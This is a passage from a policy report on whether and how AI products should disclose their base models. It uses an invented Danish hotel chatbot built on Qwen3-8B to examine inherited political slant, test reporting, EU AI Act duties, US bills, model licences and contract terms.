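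The comparison works better for finding products that need retesting. Suppose a researcher discovers that one revision of Qwen3-8B gives false answers about Taiwanese passports. A hotel chain with records for all its software could find every product built on that revision in minutes, instead of writing to each supplier. Tarnholt could reply with a status used for security flaws, such as "not affected", and attach its test results. This is the best argument for recording parent models, even though their names don't predict how much of their political behaviour remains in a product.

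### Attaching test results

Both formats can already record such results. In OWASP CycloneDX, a test score can include a confidence interval and a "slice", the part of the test that the score covers. SPDX can record what a model was tested on and link to evidence. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's two performance elements cover only security and operations, such as uptime, so Tarnholt would have to list political results under the model's known limitations or link to an outside report.

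Suppose Maren avoids 6 of 300 questions about China in Danish (2 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.9 to 4.3) and 45 of the same 300 in traditional Chinese (15 per cent, with an interval of about 11.4 to 19.5). A single average of 8.5 per cent would mislead both a hotel in Aarhus and one with many Taiwanese guests. Reporting each language separately prevents this.

For anyone to repeat the test, the entry would need to list the question set, the judge, the settings and the hash of the weights along with the score, and say whether the system prompt and search tool were on. It should count refusals separately from answers that repeat state framing, because training can reduce one without reducing the other. It should also include the base model's score on the same questions, so that a buyer can tell what Maren kept from Qwen and what Tarnholt changed.

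Testing both Maren and its base model isn't a large job. Asking each of them 300 questions and 300 matched control questions in three languages produces 3,600 answers. CTGT's LineageEval would be a reasonable starting point for Chinese subjects, though it has only 152 pairs. A product built on a Russian or American model would need different questions.

Who runs the test matters more than the cost. Tarnholt knows its product best, but it wants to make sales, so it could choose an easy test or publish only its best result. It could also make an honest mistake, as Perplexity did when it tested an uncompressed model while its API ran a compressed one. Hotels have the right incentive but usually lack the expertise. Government institutes have the expertise, and CAISI already measures how often models repeat the Chinese government's narratives, but a Danish buyer may not want the US government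 to choose the questions.

In practice, the supplier could run a public question set and sign the results, and an independent laboratory could repeat part of the test on the finished product. CISA's rules allow this because the author of a record does not have to be the company that made the component. The laboratory should keep some of its questions private, since a supplier could train its model on the published ones.

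Results also go out of date. CISA expects a new SBOM for every software version, but it warns that cloud services change so often that constant updates could overwhelm both sides. Tarnholt might edit Maren's system prompt every week and replace its weights twice a year. Tarnholt could run the full test on each new set of weights and a short one after each prompt change, and record the date and the prompt's hash with each result. The buyer could then see which version of the product each result describes.

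## Laws, licences and contracts on naming the base model

Tarnholt, the invented Danish supplier, could probably sell Maren across Europe without mentioning Qwen. The EU's AI Act makes some developers name the model they started from, but Tarnholt has done far too little training to be one of them. Hotel guests have a right to know that Maren is an AI system, but not which model it runs on.

### What the AI Act requires of model developers

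The relevant duties apply to the provider of a general-purpose AI model, which is the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and offers it in the EU under its own name. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a text-generating model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), a computer's basic arithmetic steps. Offering a model for download places it on the EU market, so a Chinese company that publishes its model's weights is a provider even if it sells nothing in Europe.

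A provider has to prepare three documents that could reveal a base model.

| Document | Who gets it | Does it name the base model? | Are open-source models exempt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | The EU's AI Office and, through it, national authorities, on request | Yes, on the Code of Practice form | Usually |
| Documentation for downstream developers | Companies that build the model into their own systems | Yes, on the same form, but the Act's own list has no such item | Usually |
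| Summary of training content | Everyone | Yes | No |

The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents of the second document. They include the model's intended tasks, licence, architecture and number of parameters, and the type and origin of its training data, but not its parent model. The voluntary Code of Practice fills this gap with its *Model Documentation Form*, which has a "Model dependencies" field for the models that a provider fine-tuned or otherwise modified. Providers who use the form must give the information in that field to downstream developers without being asked.

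The form gives downstream developers less information about teacher models, disclosing only that the training data included synthetic text. The names of the models that generated it go only to regulators, on request. A developer building on the Llama model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 would therefore see Llama in the form but not R1, the likely source of the distilled model's political refusals. The developer might still find R1 named in the public summary, which has a section on synthetic data. The form's entry on measures against bias also goes only to regulators.

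Many companies that build on Chinese weights have no right to the contents of the first two documents. The Commission exempts models with public weights and a truly free and open-source licence, unless they pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Kimi K3's licence requires large hosting companies to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, so the licence may not qualify as free.

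Providers of open-source models must also publish the public summary. The European Commission's (2025) template for it also has a "Model dependencies" field. In its July 2026 summary for Apertus 1.5, the Swiss National AI Institute (2026) entered "N/A", since it hadn't started from another company's model. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to fine a provider that publishes no summary up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025.

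### When a company that modifies a model must name it

In the Commission's view, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider only if its own training uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of 10²³ FLOP instead, or a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk, according to the law firm Freshfields.

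Maren falls far below even the lowest of these limits. A common rule of thumb puts the computing for training at six operations per parameter per token. If Tarnholt's 15,000 conversations average 1,000 tokens each, one pass through them with an 8-billion-parameter model takes:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10⁷) ≈ 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

A third of 10²³ is about 3.3 × 10²², roughly 46,000 times as much. Fine-tuning on ordinary product data will almost never reach the limit, but heavy continued pretraining might. The smaller version of Llemma came from Llama 2 after about 700 billion more tokens of training, or 35 per cent of Llama 2's original amount, so a single company that did all of that training would narrowly exceed the limit. Cursor's developer would be well over it if Kimi accounted for only a quarter of Composer 2's computing and if a coding model counts as general-purpose.

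A company over the limit has to document only its own changes and training data. But the European Commission's other *General FAQ*, on training summaries, also requires it to disclose the name of the model it modified. The companies that have changed their base model most are therefore the most certain to have to name it.

Computing power is a poor measure of how much a model's political behaviour has changed, since ten examples were enough to make a Qwen model censor most questions about Taiwan. The threshold was presumably meant to spare small developers the paperwork required of a full model provider, which is sensible, but it also exempts them from naming the parent model, which would take only one line.

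The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes the resulting gap. If fine-tuning stays below the threshold, responsibility seems to remain with the original provider, who didn't make the change and may not know about it. Possibly nobody updates the documentation, even though the new model may have different biases. The one likely exception, according to Orrick, is a modified model sold under the modifier's own name or trademark. That exception would cover many renamed derivatives, which is hard to reconcile with the Commission's statement that modifiers become providers only in exceptional cases. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

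### What users must be told

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the Act has required chatbot providers to make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) describe the required notice as information about the "artificial, non-human nature" of the other party and give "You are interacting with an AI system" as suitable wording. An AI agent that books a table or negotiates a contract must also disclose whom it acts for, but neither disclosure has to name the model.

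A code assistant offered only to professional developers needs no notice that it is an AI system, because the Commission considers that obvious to them.

Consumer law might help in a few cases. It requires sellers to describe a product's main characteristics and prohibits misleading omissions. The European Commission lists a product's use of AI as a possible main characteristic but doesn't mention the base model. A company that advertised its assistant as European-made while running DeepSeek's unmodified weights could still be misleading its customers, but a court would have to decide that.

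Recent amendments to the EU's AI Act haven't changed the position. The Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) lists its main effects as delays, lighter requirements for some businesses and new prohibitions. It kept the duty to identify chatbots as AI, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, but postponed many of the rules for high-risk uses to 2 December 2027. Since 2 December 2026, the output of older products has also had to contain machine-readable marks, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. These marks show that a text came from AI but don't identify which one.

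### Whether Europeans could meet state narratives unknowingly

In *Guided Intelligence*, Colville and colleagues warn that European citizens could plausibly encounter Chinese government narratives in a chatbot without knowing where the underlying model came from. They describe how a developer outside the EU could modify DeepSeek, rename it and upload it to Hugging Face, where a European company could then download it and offer it to the public.

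For an ordinary chatbot, the first developer has no clear duty to publish a summary of its training data unless its training passes the one-third limit. The European company becomes the provider of an AI system, so it must tell users that they are talking to AI. DeepSeek may have to publish a summary of its own training data, but that summary would not show users of the European chatbot that it is built on DeepSeek's model.

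Some evidence also suggests that such products would carry the narratives. Colville and colleagues found the same patterns of control in models that companies in California and Germany had built on DeepSeek. They also cite a survey from the first half of 2025 in which 87 per cent of 292 European AI users, including developers, were willing to use Chinese models. The survey measured willingness, not actual use, and nobody has counted how many European chatbots have an undisclosed Chinese base or how often their users ask about China.

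Colville and colleagues also think the Act encourages companies to retrain Chinese models as little as possible, because substantial retraining would make them providers. This part of their argument is weaker, because the threshold is too high to influence companies much. A company could fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model on thousands of political questions and remain tens of thousands of times below it. Cost and lack of expertise are probably much bigger reasons why companies do so little retraining.

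### American rules and bills, and two Asian examples

The United States regulates the political behaviour of AI mainly through federal purchasing. In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance on writing these principles into contracts. A vendor can meet the neutrality principle partly by disclosing documents such as its system prompt or evaluations.

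The order doesn't require vendors to name a base model, and it is poorly suited to dealing with slant inherited from one. It prohibits developers from *intentionally* encoding partisan judgements that users can't see. A contractor that fine-tuned Qwen on tax law and never tested its answers about Taiwan hasn't intentionally encoded any partisan judgements.

ThePrint reports that the No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in the House in June 2025, would bar executive agencies from using AI models from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with exemptions for purposes such as research. A federal council would keep a list of the models. An agency applying the list to a product like Maren would need to know the product's base model, and the law would have to specify whether a Danish derivative of Qwen counts as Chinese.

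The bill closest to a general naming rule is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (H.R. 8094, 2026). A bipartisan group introduced it on 26 March 2026, and it went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce the same day. It would have the Federal Trade Commission write disclosure rules for certain large models within a year and set up a central website. According to LegisLetter's *H.R. 8094* (2026), a company building on another model would have to link to that model's disclosure, and publish its own disclosure once it had retrained the model or significantly changed it. The link would show customers which model the product was built on.

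The bill exempts fully open-source models, which could defeat this purpose. If the exemption covered Qwen, a company that built on Qwen would have no disclosure to link to. If "fully open-source" requires published training data as well as weights, the exemption would cover few Chinese models.

US House committees have also asked Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash which models they use, but the answers go to the committees, not to the companies' customers.

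In Japan, some derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen count as "domestic base models" in government projects, so a national label can hide a model's origin. "Domestic" is defensible as a description of the company that did the later training. But a ministry that chose such a model for its Japanese outlook might get answers about the Senkaku Islands that reflect Alibaba's training.

Since 2024, China's Cyberspace Administration has issued notices telling providers in the Chinese market whose apps use a filed model to show the model's name and filing number in a prominent place or on the product's details page. The purpose is state control, but the rule suggests that naming a model is practical for ordinary app developers.

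### What licences require

Where the law allows silence, the base model's licence may not. Licences differ widely on this point.

| Licence | What it requires | Must a small hosted product name the base to its users? |
|---|---|---|
| MIT, used for DeepSeek-R1 | Keep the copyright notice with copies | No |
| Apache 2.0, used for Qwen3 | Keep notices with copies and mark changed files | No |
| Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 | Display "Kimi K2" in large commercial products | No |
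| Meta's licence for Llama 3.1 and later | Display "Built with Llama" | Yes, though not necessarily in the product itself |

The MIT and Apache licences were written for ordinary software, and they require anyone who distributes copies to include the licence notices. A company that runs Qwen on its own servers and sends customers only answers doesn't give them a copy, so this requirement doesn't apply. A developer who publishes modified weights is distributing a copy and must include the notices. For example, a developer who uploaded a modified version of an MIT-licensed DeepSeek model without DeepSeek's notice would break the licence. If the developer kept the notice, a European company that downloaded the model could see DeepSeek's name in the files, but the users of that company's product still couldn't.

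Kimi K2's terms require makers of large commercial products to "prominently display 'Kimi K2' on the user interface". The clause on Moonshot AI's page applies to products with more than 100 million monthly active users or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, including products that use derivative models. The revenue limit is equivalent to $240 million a year, so a start-up earning $200 million a year would fall below it.

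Kimi K3's licence has a different threshold. A company that sells access to hosted models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates together earn more than $20 million over any 12 months (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Private agreements can replace a public licence's terms. Anysphere used Kimi K2.5 through what Moonshot called an authorised commercial partnership, so we can't tell from the public licence alone whether Cursor had to display the name.

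Meta's terms are the broadest. Anyone who offers a product containing Llama or a derivative must display "Built with Llama", though a notice on an about page or in the product's documentation is enough. If a company distributes a model trained from Llama or on Llama's output, the model's name must begin with "Llama". This naming rule therefore covers distillation, which the other three licences leave out. The rule is also easy to ignore. DeepSeek trained a Llama model on the output of its own R1 model and named it DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which does not begin with "Llama".

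Licences are a weak basis for public disclosure. The base model's developer writes the terms to get credit or revenue. Generally only that developer can enforce them, so a hotel guest, for example, can't enforce Moonshot's licence against a supplier.

A licence might even impose political limits. Seth Hays of CEPA, a policy institute in Washington, points to a Tencent licence that bans uses that disrespect the "social ethics and moral standards of other countries or regions". Hays notes that the wording resembles a Chinese regulation on AI output and thinks the clause could cover descriptions of the Cultural Revolution or of Taiwan's status. That reading is possible, but Hays gives no case in which Tencent has enforced the clause this way. The practical risk is greatest for a company that wants to remove a model's censorship through further training and would have to argue about the licence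 in a Chinese court.

### What buyers can demand by contract

A business customer can ask for much more than the law or a licence gives it. The law firm Foley's *AI Bills of Materials (AI-BOMs) and Model Provenance* recommends contract terms for manufacturers worried about cyberattacks, and most of them would suit a hotel chain buying Maren:

- **A defined record.** The contract lists what Tarnholt must disclose, including models, datasets and outside services.
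- **A history of the model.** Tarnholt documents where Maren came from, how it was fine-tuned and tested, and what its known limitations are.
- **Notice of changes.** Tarnholt tells the chain about a new base model or retraining before it reaches guests. Boox's customers had no such warning.
- **Responsibility for errors.** Tarnholt confirms that the record is accurate and complete, and the chain can audit it if a mistake contributes to a failure.
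- **The same duties for suppliers.** If Tarnholt buys training conversations from a data company, that company has to disclose which model wrote them.

Finally, Foley recommends using these records in purchasing decisions and investigations. Foley also warns that a vendor's own statement may not be enough in serious litigation, so the chain could reserve the right to have an expert compare Maren's weights with Qwen's.

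These terms describe the product's parts, so the chain should add a term about its answers. Tarnholt could agree to run a named set of political questions on each new version and share the results. The contract should also specify what happens after a bad result, such as a deadline for correction and then a right to cancel, because otherwise the chain would still have to pay after learning about a problem.

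Contracts do little for customers without bargaining power. A chain with 300 hotels can negotiate these terms, but a family guesthouse has to accept Tarnholt's standard ones, and someone using a free chatbot has no leverage.

### Who should know the base model's name

Disclosure only to regulators protects companies' secrets best. Under the AI Act, the AI Office can request only the items on the form that it strictly needs for a task, and confidentiality rules cover what it receives. But a regulator who isn't looking for political slant has little reason to ask for the information. Some governments also benefit from the slant. An official pleased that Krutrim's chatbot wouldn't discuss Narendra Modi would be unlikely to publicise the reason.

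Buyers have better reasons to ask which base model a product uses, since they can test the product or choose another. Disclosing the model only to buyers would cover most business software, but it would leave out consumers and the researchers and journalists who have found much of what is known about inheritance from base models. A Reddit user exposed Boox's new assistant, and another outsider found Kimi's name in Cursor's traffic.

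Publicly naming a product's base model is more useful to the few people who can act on it for everyone else than to most users. If a researcher finds that one version of Qwen gives false answers about Taiwanese passports, a public register would show which products to retest, unlike a confidential file in Brussels or a clause in a private contract. Don Beyer, the sponsor of H.R. 8094, argues that public disclosure would help users decide whether to trust a model (Alston & Bird, 2026). That is optimistic, because few users know what Qwen is or how a derivative differs from it.

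Colville and colleagues want the EU to make companies prominently disclose any third-party foundation model they use, and they expect this to add no financial or bureaucratic burden. It would add almost no burden for Tarnholt, which knows that it downloaded Qwen, but it would for a company three steps from the original model whose immediate supplier kept no record. The law would have to make each company give the base model's name to the companies it supplies, and accept "unknown" from a company that had asked its own supplier and got no answer.

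**Trade secrets.** Companies can fairly object that their choice of base model is commercially valuable. Rivals could copy a good choice, and customers might ask why they are paying so much for a product built on free weights. Article 53 of the AI Act, as reproduced by Better Regulation, protects trade secrets in the documents for downstream developers. But the EU already requires companies that heavily modify a model to name it publicly, so it evidently doesn't regard the name as too sensitive to publish. Companies can still keep their data, training methods and prompts secret. The base model's name is also hard to keep secret. Two researchers independently linked Writer's Palmyra X5 to Qwen3 by asking inexpensive questions.

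Security is a better reason for caution about naming the base model. Colville and colleagues found that some models built on Qwen and DeepSeek also inherit those models' weakness to simple tricks for extracting dangerous information. An attacker who knew the base model would know which tricks to try first. This would probably help only a little, since anyone can try the known tricks on any chatbot in a few minutes. Buyers could use the same information to decide which weaknesses to test for.

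A label such as "contains Chinese AI" would predict a product's behaviour poorly, since the Japanese derivatives of Qwen differed widely and an Nvidia model gave some party-line answers. Buyers who saw only a country's name would reject some good products and trust some bad ones.

This objection is strong against national labels and rules that apply only to foreign models, but much weaker against naming the exact model and version. A label such as "Built on Qwen3-8B, chat version" lets a buyer look up tests of that model and ask what the supplier has changed. Some buyers will still notice only that the model is Chinese, but a rule that covered Llama, Mistral and GPT equally would at least avoid singling out one country. It would also help buyers who worry about American or French slant.

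**Unread labels.** The Commission warns of "banner blindness", people's habit of ignoring notices they see too often. Adding a model's name to every chat window would probably make this worse and inform almost nobody. The name belongs on a product information page and in a machine-readable register, where a purchasing department's software or a researcher can find it. Like a restaurant's inspection report, this information is useful even if only a few people check it and tell others.

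### Bans and mandatory tests

A ban on Chinese models would be simpler for an agency to explain than a disclosure rule, and it might serve other purposes, such as reducing dependence on a rival country's suppliers. But it would be a crude remedy for inherited censorship, because it would exclude R1 1776 and admit Nvidia's Nemotron Cascade 2. It also can't work without disclosure, because an agency that doesn't know a product's base model can't tell whether the ban applies. If disclosure is voluntary, a ban gives sellers a reason not to name the base model.

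Mandatory tests measure a product's behaviour directly. They would detect slant from any source, including a teacher model, a system prompt or Chinese state media in an American company's training data. A derivative model would pass if its developer had removed the slant.

The difficulty with a compulsory political test for AI is that somebody has to choose the questions and decide what counts as a pass. China already has such a test, and it is a large part of the reason that products built on Chinese models inherit censorship. A democratic government would presumably write a better test, but each new administration could revise it, and developers would have a strong incentive to train their models to give the government's preferred answers, as Chinese developers do.

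A law could avoid much of this by requiring companies to publish test results without setting a pass mark. It could cover products that answer open questions from the public and exempt those that only sort messages or convert invoices. Companies could choose from several public question sets, written by groups in different countries, and would have to report their base model's score beside the product's. Buyers in Taipei and Warsaw could then judge the same scores by different standards.
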